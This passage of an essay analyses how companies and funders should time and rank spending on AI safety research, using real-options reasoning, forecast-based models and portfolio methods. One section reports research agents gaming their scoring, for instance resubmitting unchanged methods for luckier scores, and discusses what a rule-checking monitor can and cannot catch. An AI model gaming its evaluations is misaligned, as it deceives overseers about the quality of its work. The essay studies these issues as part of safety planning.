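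Closing such a team is also hard to reverse. Pindyck mentions that the costs of hiring, training and firing make such decisions harder to undo, and researchers who leave take much of their knowledge with them. When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, it lost some of that knowledge as well as that year's research. A company that compared the savings from a closure only with the value of the team's current projects would leave out the lost knowledge and the cost of rebuilding the team.

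### Objections to the options view

The threshold formula requires an estimate of volatility, which nobody has for most safety work. An oil company can estimate volatility from decades of oil prices, but no traded asset has a price that follows the value of oversight research. Shares in AI developers would be a poor substitute, since a dangerous advance could raise their price while making the research more urgent.

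The missing market also makes it harder to choose a discount rate. Pindyck explains that a firm can still find the best plan by comparing the expected value of each strategy, but that no theory determines the correct rate without strong assumptions about the decision-maker's preferences. *Valuing Real Options without a Perfect Spanning Asset* (Henderson, 2004) covers projects that no traded asset matches exactly. This is useful when a rough match exists, but safety research usually has none.

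The company can make many safety decisions without the formula. The rebuild calculation uses only a few probabilities and costs, which the company's lawyers and engineers can debate, and doesn't require a volatility estimate. Where the company does use the formula, it can try a range of volatilities. For a $20 million project with a 4% cost of waiting, raising the volatility from 10% to 40% raises the threshold from $28 million to $75 million. The theoretical research has an estimated benefit to society of $100 million, which exceeds even the higher threshold. The weak point in this case is the $100 million estimate, which changing the volatility does not make more reliable.

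A firm that waits may lose the opportunity to a rival. McDonald and Siegel account for this by letting a project's value shrink as competitors enter. With an expected decline of 5% a year, the threshold falls from twice the cost to about 1.2 times. They also allow for a sudden event, such as a rival's better product, that makes the project worthless. A yearly chance of about 10% of such an event lowers the threshold from twice the cost to about 1.33 times.

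In safety research, however, rivals make waiting more attractive, because a company can copy what a competitor publishes. Each company may be right to wait, but if they all do, nobody does the research. Real options analysis cannot solve this, because it values the option for one decision-maker at a time. An outside funder that counts everyone's benefit has less reason to wait.

The most practical worry about options reasoning is that it gives managers a respectable excuse to delay spending. Gordon (2007), in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, told the US Congress that it is often best to defer some security investments because their benefits are so hard to estimate. He also warned that the difficulty of estimating risks "should not be used as an excuse" for failing to estimate them. The two statements are compatible, but a finance director looking for savings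 may cite only the first.

In the rebuild example, the company could keep delaying indefinitely without making an obvious mistake. Suppose the final standard has not appeared after a year, and waiting has cost the company $6 million. The company can't recover that money, so it rightly ignores the loss when it compares the costs again. Building still costs an expected $30 million. If the company assumes the standard is certain to arrive within the next year, waiting still costs $26 million, so it waits again. By the end of the second year, it has lost $12 million to avoid a rebuild with an expected cost of $10 million.

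After each missed date, the company should lower its estimate of the chance that the standard will appear in the coming year, rather than assume it is about to arrive. Once the estimate falls below 60%, the company should build. Before it starts waiting, it can write down this threshold, the date of the next review, and who must then approve the spending. Someone outside the finance department should make the estimate, because the people who save money by waiting are likely to believe the next date.

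## When long-horizon research has to begin

Long-horizon research is often slow, so a company that waits until a danger is obvious may get its answer too late. Waiting for better information does little harm when the work is quick, because the company can still act once it knows more. Lead time is the time between starting research and having a usable result. It includes the work that follows a discovery, such as testing the method on a full-size model and teaching engineers to run it.

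Suppose a company is sure it will need a certain method by the end of 2035. If the method takes three years to develop, the company can start as late as the beginning of 2033. If it takes nine years, the company has to start by the beginning of 2027. Two companies can therefore agree about when dangerous systems will arrive and still disagree about whether the research is urgent.

### Why more money may not shorten the work

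Some research has to be done in sequence. A team might train a model, study how it misbehaves, design a remedy and then retrain the model. The team can't design the remedy until it has seen the misbehaviour. In his July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Toby Ord calls this serial depth and compares it to building a skyscraper one storey at a time.

Say a programme takes 36 months, with 24 spent on steps that must be done one after another and 12 on work that more people could share, such as labelling examples. Doubling the staff cuts the programme to 30 months, and ten times the staff cuts it to about 25, but no budget can cut it below 24.

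Serial depth was the part of the essay Ord was least certain about. The business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most, which would justify starting research a few years early but not several decades.

### What a year of delay costs

Suppose a three-year programme is worth $100 million if it finishes before anyone needs the result, and nothing otherwise. It has a 70% chance of finishing in time if it starts now and a 55% chance if it starts a year later. The delay lowers its expected value by $15 million, from $70 million to $55 million.

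The whole $15 million comes from the chance that the need arises during the fourth year. If the need arises earlier, the programme is too late whichever start the company chooses, and if it arises later, either start is early enough. For a programme with value *V* and lead time *L*, and a need that arises at time *T*, a delay of *d* costs

$$V \times P(L < T \le L+d).$$

Waiting may also make the research cheaper. If the programme costs $40 million now and half as much next year, starting now is worth $30 million (70 − 40) and waiting is worth $35 million (55 − 20). But if the price could either halve or stay the same, waiting is better only if the chance that it halves is above 75%.

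### Whether to work on early or late dangers

Ord's essay gives another reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. People see distant problems poorly, so research done decades early may address the wrong risk or duplicate work that others would have done anyway. He thought it plausible that early research on specific risks was worth less than a tenth of the same work done later. Work that enlarges the field or improves its direction could be worth ten times as much if done early. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on that work and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards.

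That decade has passed. Ord also relied on a survey in which the median expert expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher by 2050. That left 25 to 35 years, which was enough time to build a field first. Someone who now expects such systems in ten years could accept all of his reasoning and still put most of the money into research.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, looked at what happens when nobody knows the date. If AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each extra researcher matters more. He compared AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argues, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done, so that an extra unit of work helps in proportion to one divided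 by that total. The value of extra work on early AI, relative to late AI, is then

$$\frac{v_S}{v_L} = \frac{p_S}{p_L}\times\frac{n_S}{n_L}\times\frac{r_L}{r_S}.$$

The subscripts *S* and *L* stand for "soon" and "later". Here *p* is the chance of facing each case, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total work people will have done on it by the time it arrives. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the medians for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on later AI, even though his colleagues thought early AI less than a quarter as likely.

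This calculation assumes that research today has no effect on how much research others do later. Cotton-Barratt's growth model assumes instead that the work on each problem grows exponentially, so a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost when AI arrives. The comparison then depends on the probabilities and on how much work people have already done on each problem. His colleagues' median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. He expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two models.

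Between five and eight people supplied each estimate, and they disagreed widely. Combining their most extreme answers in the direct model gives ratios from about 0.12 to 153. Cotton-Barratt was hesitant to take the outputs at face value. The models are more useful for seeing the effect of changing one input. The input that has changed most since 2015 is the probability of early AI, which in his models means AI that arrives by 2035. If early and late arrival are now equally likely and the other medians still hold, the ratio in favour of early work is 15 to 1 in the direct model and 3 to 1 in the growth model. The growth model favours early work whenever early arrival makes up more than 25% of the combined probability of early and late arrival.

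### How fast to spend a safety fund

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how much of its money a philanthropic fund should spend each year. The fund starts with $4 billion, which it can spend on safety research, spend on influencing how others develop AI, or invest. The fund grows by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5% over a decade. Extra spending in any one year brings diminishing returns.

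The chance that AI goes well follows an S-shaped curve. A little research and influence barely changes it, a moderate amount raises it steeply, and beyond that more adds little. Cook and Corlouer then solved numerically for the spending schedule that gives the best overall chance. These are the average yearly rates for 2022 to 2030, as shares of the fund:

| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
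|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The last row has ranges because Cook and Corlouer's text gives slightly different figures in different places. They put actual spending at no more than 3% a year, below every figure in the table.

The S-shaped curve explains why a harder problem calls for more spending in the first column but less in the other two. If AI is close, the funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve at all. If AI is decades away, small sums do little now, and the funder does better to let the money grow until it can pay for a serious attempt. Timing also matters more when AI is close. The best schedule beats spending a steady 4% a year by 39% if the problem is of medium difficulty and the median is 2030, but by less than 2% if the problem is hard and the median is 2050.

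Cook and Corlouer's model does not include a real lead time for research. The "serial" research they test becomes more expensive as knowledge accumulates, but it does not take a minimum number of years. Their funder also does much better with a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AI arrives that lets it spend 20% of its money in a final year. That money could fund quick experiments but not a three-year programme.

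Cook and Corlouer stress that their inputs are guesses and say that their model handles research funded by others poorly. The growth rate was also unreliable. They name the FTX Foundation as an important funder, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed less than three weeks after they published. A chance of losing the fund works like a higher discount rate, which in their model means spending sooner.

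### Dividing computing power as AI becomes more dangerous

A developer can't save computing power as a fund saves money, because unused chip time is lost. Gan therefore studies how a developer should divide its compute at each stage of a scenario that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it beats top human experts at almost all mental work. At Gan's starting split of 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, the scenario lasts 18 months. Total compute doubles every six months.

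The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, the chance per month that it happens if it hasn't happened already, is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}, \qquad P = 1-e^{-H}.$$

*F* is the capability of the best model and *Ḟ* is how fast that capability grows. The term *h* is the danger of having such a model in use, which accumulates every month. The term *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger model, however quickly the developer takes it. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, *H* is the total hazard over the period, and *P* is the probability of catastrophe.

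Because *e*⁻ˢ multiplies all the danger, research that halves the hazard in one month also leaves it at half what it would otherwise be in every later month. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of capability development, so knowledge gained early is ready before most of the danger arrives. Customers also lose less when safety research happens early, because the chips they go without are fewer and the models are weaker.

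Without extra safety research, the probability of catastrophe in the main scenario is 75%. Raising safety's share of compute to a constant 14.8%, with the increase taken from customers, lowers the probability to 58%. If customers give up the same total but most of it early, the probability falls to 51%. Safety's share then starts at more than a third of all compute and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. A simpler rule gives safety 26% for the first three-tenths of the capability gain and 5% after that, which results in a probability of 52%.

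Gan also runs a milder scenario, in which the early-heavy rule lowers the probability from 25% to 14%. The total hazard falls by almost half in both scenarios. Customers give up the equivalent of about two months of average service.

The compute could come from capability research instead. Each unit taken from it reduces hazard 25% more than a unit taken from customers, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that become available when capability research finishes. The more compute customers would receive at that point, the more they lose from the delay, so above the 63.5% threshold Gan takes the compute from customers.

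Once capability research takes more than 64% of compute, it is a cheaper source of compute than serving customers, however many chips customers could use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. This suggests slowing capability research, but the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

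These results come from an invented scenario in a single-author preprint and are not estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the productivity of safety research to fit the group's judgment that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40%, and therefore assumed that safety research works well. Gan also assumed that the danger ends once the final system exists. In a variant where the danger continues, a constant rule with the same budget leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

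### When nobody knows how well safety research works

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) drops the assumption that the productivity is known. A regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk will never exceed a ceiling of about 1% and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late. The regulator limits the delay because a rival could otherwise catch up.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity Gan fitted, this takes about 17 months even if the developer puts every chip into safety. In the scenario, a twentyfold increase in safety compute, from 5% of the total to 100%, makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast. A developer that discovers the danger a year before the deadline therefore can't meet the ceiling.

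Development can last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay. If the productivity of safety research is less than 57% of the value Gan fitted, no division of compute would allow both promises to be kept.

Gan proposes doing the safety research first, then developing the models late but at the original pace. Since compute quadruples in a year, a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its chips to match that pace, and can use the rest for safety. One version of this plan leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe at the lowest productivity for which the developer can keep both promises. But the developer can't serve customers for the first two years, so no company that depends on sales would adopt the plan voluntarily.

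If the developer knew that research was as productive as Gan's fitted estimate, it could spend only seven and a half months learning first, and customers would lose about 4% of five years' services instead of 13%. Evidence about how well safety research works can therefore be very valuable even before the research solves anything. As Gan acknowledges, nobody has yet measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, and a pilot of one method would provide only a small part of that evidence.

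### Waiting for automated researchers

The most plausible reason to expect safety research to become much cheaper is that AI systems may soon do much of it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this for Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using research agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 to try to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, leaking private information and agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs.

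For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour. A separate program rejected methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour or used test data, and the researchers excluded those that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

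The agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. The best ones also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of its gap. The version Anthropic released had closed 72%.

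The headline figures make the comparison with people look stronger than it is. The 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not test or revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic contrasts 85% for the agents with 20% for people, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents find promising methods for people to refine.

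The choice of problems limits the results more. Chen and colleagues picked failures that public tests can already measure. The paper's title restricts the claim to "well-characterized" failures, a limit missing from the title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They contrast these failures with problems where it is hard to judge whether an answer is right, such as supervising systems more capable than people. The example company's oversight research is one of these harder problems.

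For those cases, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even if AI systems don't sabotage the work, automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developer would then train its next model in the false belief that the model was safe. Chen and colleagues did catch their agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. This was possible because the rules were clear and a monitor could read every step. A monitor that looks for broken rules would not catch a mistaken theory of how AI systems acquire goals.

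The boundary may be moving. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. This is closer to oversight research, though it is only one problem.

Automated researchers could also bring the deadline closer, since agents that can do safety research can probably do capability research too. In the three-year programme, waiting for the price to halve was worth $5 million more than starting now. If faster capability research lowered the late programme's chance of finishing in time from 55% to 45%, waiting would be worth $25 million, which is $5 million less than starting now.

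The company may be able to start part of the programme now and leave the rest until later. Agents need good tests, and when Chen and colleagues had them optimise for a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others. People therefore have to define the problem and build several tests first. Suppose that this takes half of the $40 million and the first year, and that agents could soon do the rest for almost nothing. If the company starts the first half now, it keeps the 70% chance and pays only $20 million, so the programme is worth $50 million. If the agents can't do the rest, the company pays for the second half as originally planned and is no worse off than if it had committed to everything at the start.

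### How forecasts of AI change the starting date

Forecasts of when AI will match people differ by decades. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power give central estimates in the 2030s. The latest large expert survey they cite gives a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, while some leaders of AI companies expect human-level systems within one to four years. Part of the difference comes from how forecasters define human-level AI, and the wording of a question alone can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. But people with similar training also disagree about the same data.

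To see how much this matters, suppose the need for the three-year programme has the same chance of arising in every year that it hasn't yet arisen. The median date then determines the cost of a year's delay:

| Median time until the need arises | Chance of finishing in time, starting now | Chance, starting in a year | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13% | 6% | $6.3 million |
| 2 years | 35% | 25% | $10.4 million |
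| 5 years | 66% | 57% | $8.5 million |
| 10 years | 81% | 76% | $5.4 million |
| 20 years | 90% | 87% | $3.1 million |

Delay reduces the programme's expected value most when the median forecast for dangerous AI is a little over two years away. With a shorter median, the programme will probably be too late even if it starts today. At a median of one or two years, its expected value is also below its $40 million cost, so the company should drop it and fund something faster. At a median of 20 years, an 8% price cut is enough to justify waiting a year.

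The company can often decide without settling on a forecast. If waiting a year would save $15 million, it should wait under every row of the table. If waiting would save $2 million, it should start now, provided the programme is worth its cost. The choice depends on the median only if waiting would save between about $3 million and $10 million. The table assumes a constant yearly risk, whereas the original example, where a year's delay cost $15 million, had an unusually large chance of the need arising in the fourth year.

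An organisation with several projects can also prepare for more than one arrival date. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin the date down, and that this uncertainty should shape the whole portfolio of work on AI. In July 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away. A funder who agrees has reason to keep paying for slow theoretical research while also funding projects that prepare for AI arriving in three years.

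Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing in advance the triggers that would make planners reconsider. Their examples include AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Such triggers work well for safeguards that a company can build in a few months. But if a trigger comes only 18 months before the danger, it is too late to begin a three-year programme, and the company can only shift its money to projects it can finish sooner.

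## Ranking projects when the budget cannot cover them all

A company may know when each research programme has to start but be unable to pay for them all. It then needs to triage the projects into those it will fund now, later or not at all.

Cooper and Edgett's *Portfolio Management* describes how some companies in fast-moving markets choose which projects to fund about four times a year. Senior managers pick the projects they must do and those they won't do, then rank the rest and fund them from the top until the money runs out. For the example company, compliance is a "must do" once its lawyers have cut the package down to what the law requires. That leaves four projects to rank, and their order depends heavily on the rule the managers use.

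### Benefit per dollar

The simplest rule is to divide each project's expected benefit by its cost. Cooper and Edgett recommend dividing by whatever is scarcest, which may be people instead of money. A cheap project could then rank low because it would occupy the company's only two specialists for a year.

They report that the rule did very well in simulations with random sets of projects. It is less reliable when a few large projects compete for a small budget. Suppose a company has $30 million left and three candidates. One costs $16 million and avoids $48 million of expected loss, or $3.00 per dollar. The other two cost $15 million each and avoid $40 million each, or $2.67 per dollar. Following the rule, the company buys the $16 million project first, can't afford another, and avoids $48 million. Buying the other two instead would avoid $80 million. The example company can prevent this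 mistake by checking every combination of its five projects, since there are only 32.

Ranking projects one at a time also goes wrong when they depend on one another. Suppose a set of tests for deception and a training method cost $10 million each. The tests are worth nothing alone and the method is worth $20 million alone, but together they are worth $80 million. The tests would rank last, although adding them to the method is worth $60 million. The company can fix this by adding the pair to the ranking as a single project. When projects overlap, valuing them separately overstates their combined benefit. Monitoring's benefit, for example, fell from $40 million to $25 million because it guarded against the same loss as the misuse safeguards.

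Projects that fail together are harder to spot. Suppose a working way to oversee advanced AI is worth $200 million, and two methods each have a 20% chance of success. If their chances are independent, at least one works 36% of the time, and the second method adds $32 million. But both may rely on a model's written reasoning accurately describing what it is doing. If that assumption decides whether they work, they succeed or fail together and the second adds nothing. A method with only a 10% chance that relies on something else would add $16 million, but it would rank below the second method if projects with the same cost were ranked individually.

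### Scoring sheets

Many benefits are hard to put in dollars, so some companies use a scoring sheet. Managers rate each project from 1 to 10 on several criteria, multiply each rating by a weight and add up the results. Cooper and Edgett's sample sheet has 19 criteria, including profit, fit with strategy and the size of the technical gap.

The weight given to each criterion can decide which project ranks first. Suppose managers score safety work on the size of the harm, the chance of success, and how neglected the work is. They give agent monitoring 5, 9 and 3, and theoretical research 10, 2 and 9. With equal weights, theoretical research leads by 21 to 17. If the chance of success counts double, monitoring leads by 26 to 23.

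Adding the ratings creates another problem, because the value of research is its chance of success multiplied by the benefit of success. If the managers lowered the theoretical project's rating for chance of success to 1, meaning no chance at all, its total would still be higher than monitoring's, at 20 to 17. A ten-point scale also understates the differences between projects. The catastrophe that the theoretical project is meant to prevent would cost 25,000 times as much as the loss that monitoring guards against, but its rating for harm is only twice as high.

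Cooper and Edgett acknowledge a related weakness: most projects end up with middling scores. They prefer to have managers rank the projects against each other on each criterion, which separates the projects but discards how far apart they are. Their sample sheet gives credit for synergy with other parts of the business, so it can partly reflect dependence between projects. But it doesn't guard against projects failing for the same reason, because two methods with the same hidden flaw would both score well.

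### Fixed shares and scenarios

A company can avoid comparing unlike projects by first dividing the budget between classes of work, then ranking projects only within each class. Cooper and Edgett call these classes "strategic buckets". Honeywell-AlliedSignal, for example, used three: fundamental research and new technology platforms, new products, and maintenance. Managers could then judge research and product improvements by different criteria.

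When the example company's managers choose what share of the $85 million budget to reserve for long-horizon research, they are also choosing between agent monitoring and theoretical research, perhaps without discussing either. If they reserve a tenth, the only long-horizon project they can afford is the pilot, and the rest of the budget covers compliance and both product safeguards. If they reserve a third, they can afford the pilot and the theoretical research, but not agent monitoring. Shares between about 12% and 29% are too large to leave enough for monitoring and too small to pay for both research projects, so the company would have to leave money unspent or fund only part of a project.

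Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, makes a similar objection about charitable giving. Grouping interventions into categories can hide the merits of individual ones, and budget shares based on past results become outdated as the value of further spending changes. Classes can also hide how projects depend on each other. If the tests for deception belong to one class and the training method to another, each manager sees only half of a good project. Spreading money across classes doesn't guarantee that projects fail independently, since agent monitoring and oversight research might both depend on AI models reasoning honestly in writing.

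Another way to divide the money is by how hard it will be to make AI safe. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out a portfolio based on three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and the useful work is to gather evidence of this and warn the world. Anthropic aimed mainly at the intermediate scenario, where it thought safety research would make the most difference, while also preparing to raise the alarm.

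To turn this into a budget, a company needs to estimate how probable each scenario is and what its money would achieve there. Suppose the theoretical research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 40,000 in the intermediate scenario and achieves nothing in the other two. If the intermediate scenario has a 40% probability, the overall reduction is 1 in 100,000, the figure in the project table. At 8%, the reduction is 1 in 500,000, and the research is barely worth its cost.

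This rule deals more directly than the earlier ones with projects that fail together, because managers have to ask which assumptions each project depends on. But they may not learn which scenario they are in until it is too late to move the money. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

Anthropic said that several later lines of work would have been impossible without reinforcement learning from human feedback, including Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue so that a person can judge between them. A funder who valued the original method only for its immediate results would have ranked it too low. But methods that share a foundation may share its faults, so funders also have reason to pay for some work that doesn't build on that method.

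### Combining several judges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises philanthropists on grants, combines the estimates of several judges instead of asking them to agree. In its "S-Process", each judge estimates how much good another dollar to each applicant would do at every level of funding. A judge might think the first $100,000 for a small research group is extremely valuable and the next $100,000 nearly useless. The funder similarly estimates the value of letting each judge direct more of the money. An app then simulates how the money would be distributed.

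Twelve judges used the process in 2024 to recommend $19.01 million of grants from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Six judges worked on a main track and three on each of two smaller tracks, Fairness and Freedom. The tracks' recommendations could differ sharply. For example, the AI Futures Project received $352,000 from the Freedom track, $71,000 from the main track and nothing from Fairness. Part of this difference presumably reflects the tracks' different purposes.

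The fund designed the process to favour projects that at least one judge is excited about. This suits long-horizon research, where one specialist may see the value of an idea that eleven others don't understand. It also exposes the funder to the judge who makes the largest mistake. If six judges estimate a project's value with independent errors that have a standard deviation of $10 million, the highest estimate will be about $13 million too high on average. In 2024 the fund added a simulated judge that used the average of everyone's estimates, and allocated $1.69 million on that basis. Averaging reduces the judges' individual errors but not the errors they share, and people who have read the same papers may well share some.

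The judges also value each application separately, so two groups that need each other's results could both look mediocre unless a judge notices the connection and raises both estimates. The judges can do this because they discuss the applications and revise their estimates during the round.

### What went with better results in companies

Researchers have compared some of these rules in practice, though only for new commercial products. Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt (1999), in *New product portfolio management*, surveyed 205 American companies about how they chose projects and how good the resulting collection was. Cooper and Edgett give the detailed figures:

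| Method | Companies that use it | Companies that rely on it most | Results where companies relied on it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial measures, such as expected profit | 77.3% | 40.4% | Worst overall: lower-value projects, poorly balanced |
| Strategy, including fixed shares | 64.8% | 26.6% | Balanced and in line with strategy |
| Charts of risk against reward | 40.6% | 8.3% | Balanced and in line with strategy |
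| Scoring sheets | 37.9% | 18.3% | Best at selecting high-value projects, and balanced |
| Yes-or-no checklists | 17.5% | 2.7% | Not given |

*Portfolio management for new product development* (Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt, 2001) reports the same pattern, but the two articles may draw on the same survey, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

Cooper and Edgett blame unreliable data, not the financial methods themselves. Companies have to choose projects early, before they have reliable financial data, so even a precise formula ranks them using bad numbers. This explanation applies even more strongly to theoretical AI safety research. A scoring sheet doesn't supply the missing data either, but its advantage is presumably that managers can use what they do know without converting it into a profit forecast.

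The survey is weaker evidence for fixed shares than it appears. One measure of success was whether projects matched the company's strategy, and companies that set their spending by strategy were likely to do well on that measure anyway. The best performers also had clear procedures, applied them to every project and used an average of 2.4 methods together. Good managers may do all of this and also choose better projects for other reasons. Cooper and Edgett also have a business interest in formal selection methods.

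*Dynamic Portfolio Management for New Product Development* (2023) reports that members of an industry research association rate their ability to select the right projects at 4 out of 10. Only about a quarter of the products that companies decide to develop succeed. Companies at least learn which products sold, whereas a funder of research against a catastrophe may never learn whether the research was needed, and so has much less chance to improve its choices.

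### The example company's last $30 million

The example company can now rank its four remaining projects. The pilot's benefit in the table is its value after subtracting the cost of the second stage, but not the pilot's own $5 million cost.

| Project | Cost | Benefit to the company | Per dollar | Benefit to everyone | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight pilot | $5 million | $31 million | $6.20 | $31 million | $6.20 |
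| Misuse safeguards | $20 million | $60 million | $3.00 | $60 million | $3.00 |
| Agent monitoring | $25 million | $40 million | $1.60 | $40 million | $1.60 |
| Theoretical research | $20 million | $0.5 million | $0.03 | $100 million | $5.00 |

The pilot and the misuse safeguards are worth funding by either measure. Together with compliance, they cost $55 million. The remaining $30 million can fund monitoring or the theoretical research, but not both, because together they cost $45 million.

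If the company counts only its own losses, monitoring leaves it $15 million better off, while the theoretical research leaves it $19.5 million worse off. If it counts everyone's losses, the theoretical research has a net benefit of $80 million, and monitoring's is still $15 million.

The count for everyone is incomplete because it leaves out any harm to outsiders that the other three projects prevent. Monitoring guards against a $400 million loss to the company. If the same incident also cost outsiders $650 million, monitoring would be as valuable as the theoretical research. An attack by AI agents on several large businesses might do that much damage, so the company should estimate the harm to outsiders before it concludes that the theoretical research is better for society.

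The estimate for the theoretical research is much less reliable. The research covers its cost only if it lowers the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe by at least 1 in 500,000. To rank above monitoring, it must lower that chance by more than about 1 in 286,000, so the ranking reverses if the company's estimate of 1 in 100,000 is about three times too high. Nobody can measure reductions this small, because confirming one of 1 in 500,000 by counting outcomes would require observing millions of civilisations as they build advanced AI.

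According to Cooper and Edgett, some businesses at the manufacturer 3M showed this kind of uncertainty by drawing each project as an ellipse on a chart of reward against chance of success, with larger ellipses for less certain estimates. On such a chart, monitoring would be a fairly small ellipse. The ellipse for the theoretical research would stretch from nearly worthless to better than everything else, and a manager who saw it would be less tempted to treat the estimate of $5.00 per dollar as a fact.

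A reasonable compromise would be to buy monitoring for $25 million and spend the last $5 million on the first quarter of the theoretical research, the one-year trial suggested earlier. Theory is easier to divide than monitoring because a few researchers can start work on a question, while a monitoring system has little value until someone is there to respond to its alarms. The final order would be compliance, the pilot, the misuse safeguards, monitoring and a first stage of theory.

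If the theoretical research really is worth $100 million, this plan loses some of that value by starting most of the research late. It also adds to the next budget, which would need $15 million to finish the theoretical research and, if the pilot succeeds, $45 million for the second stage of the oversight work. Monitoring and the misuse safeguards will probably need more money then too. Managers who postpone the theoretical research now could easily postpone it again, so they should decide in advance which result would release the $15 million and where the money would come from.

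If the company charges the compliance package to the product, it can afford all four other projects. If the package stays in the safety budget, the company must drop either monitoring or theory. For a company that counts everyone's losses and would otherwise buy all four, the package costs its $30 million price plus the $15 million net benefit lost by dropping monitoring. The product would then have to earn at least $45 million, instead of $30 million, to justify the package.

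### Proposals for a minimum share

A company that counts only its own losses will keep ranking theoretical research last. Some researchers have therefore proposed a minimum for safety spending, set from outside the company. Gan notes that in 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

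The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government require AI developers to devote minimum shares of their computing power to certain uses. For example, developers would have to use at least 70% to serve customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The group calls its proposals tentative and would start with a much smaller safety minimum, such as 5%. It recommends a pilot with a minimum of 5 to 20%.

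Dean and Larsen's November 2026 proposal would instead have developers disclose and limit their capability research. In their example, a developer cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. The remaining 29% covers safeguards, research that does little for capability, and idle chips. This limit doesn't by itself require the developer to spend any of that 29% on safety research, so the developer could use the freed compute to serve even more customers.

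These proposals divide a company's whole research budget or all of its compute. They help by making the safety budget larger, but they don't include a way to rank the projects within it. A developer could meet Bengio's one-third with product safeguards and work on ethical use, without funding any theory. To change the example company's ranking, a rule would need a separate minimum for long-horizon research.

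A minimum that applies to every developer has an advantage over a voluntary one, because it reduces each company's fear of falling behind its rivals. It may also cover work that other rules miss. The AI Futures Project thinks a limit on each company's risk would be the best regulation if governments could run it well, but concedes that it may not do enough to encourage long-run safety research. A company can satisfy a monthly risk limit by making today's systems safer.

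IFP, an American policy research group, proposes an alternative to a standing share of the budget. Officials would set thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. Only after crossing one would companies have a reason to move resources, either to new applications of AI or to making automated research safer. This avoids spending on a danger that never appears, but slow research may not finish in time if it starts only when a company crosses a threshold.

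### Relabelling and wasted money

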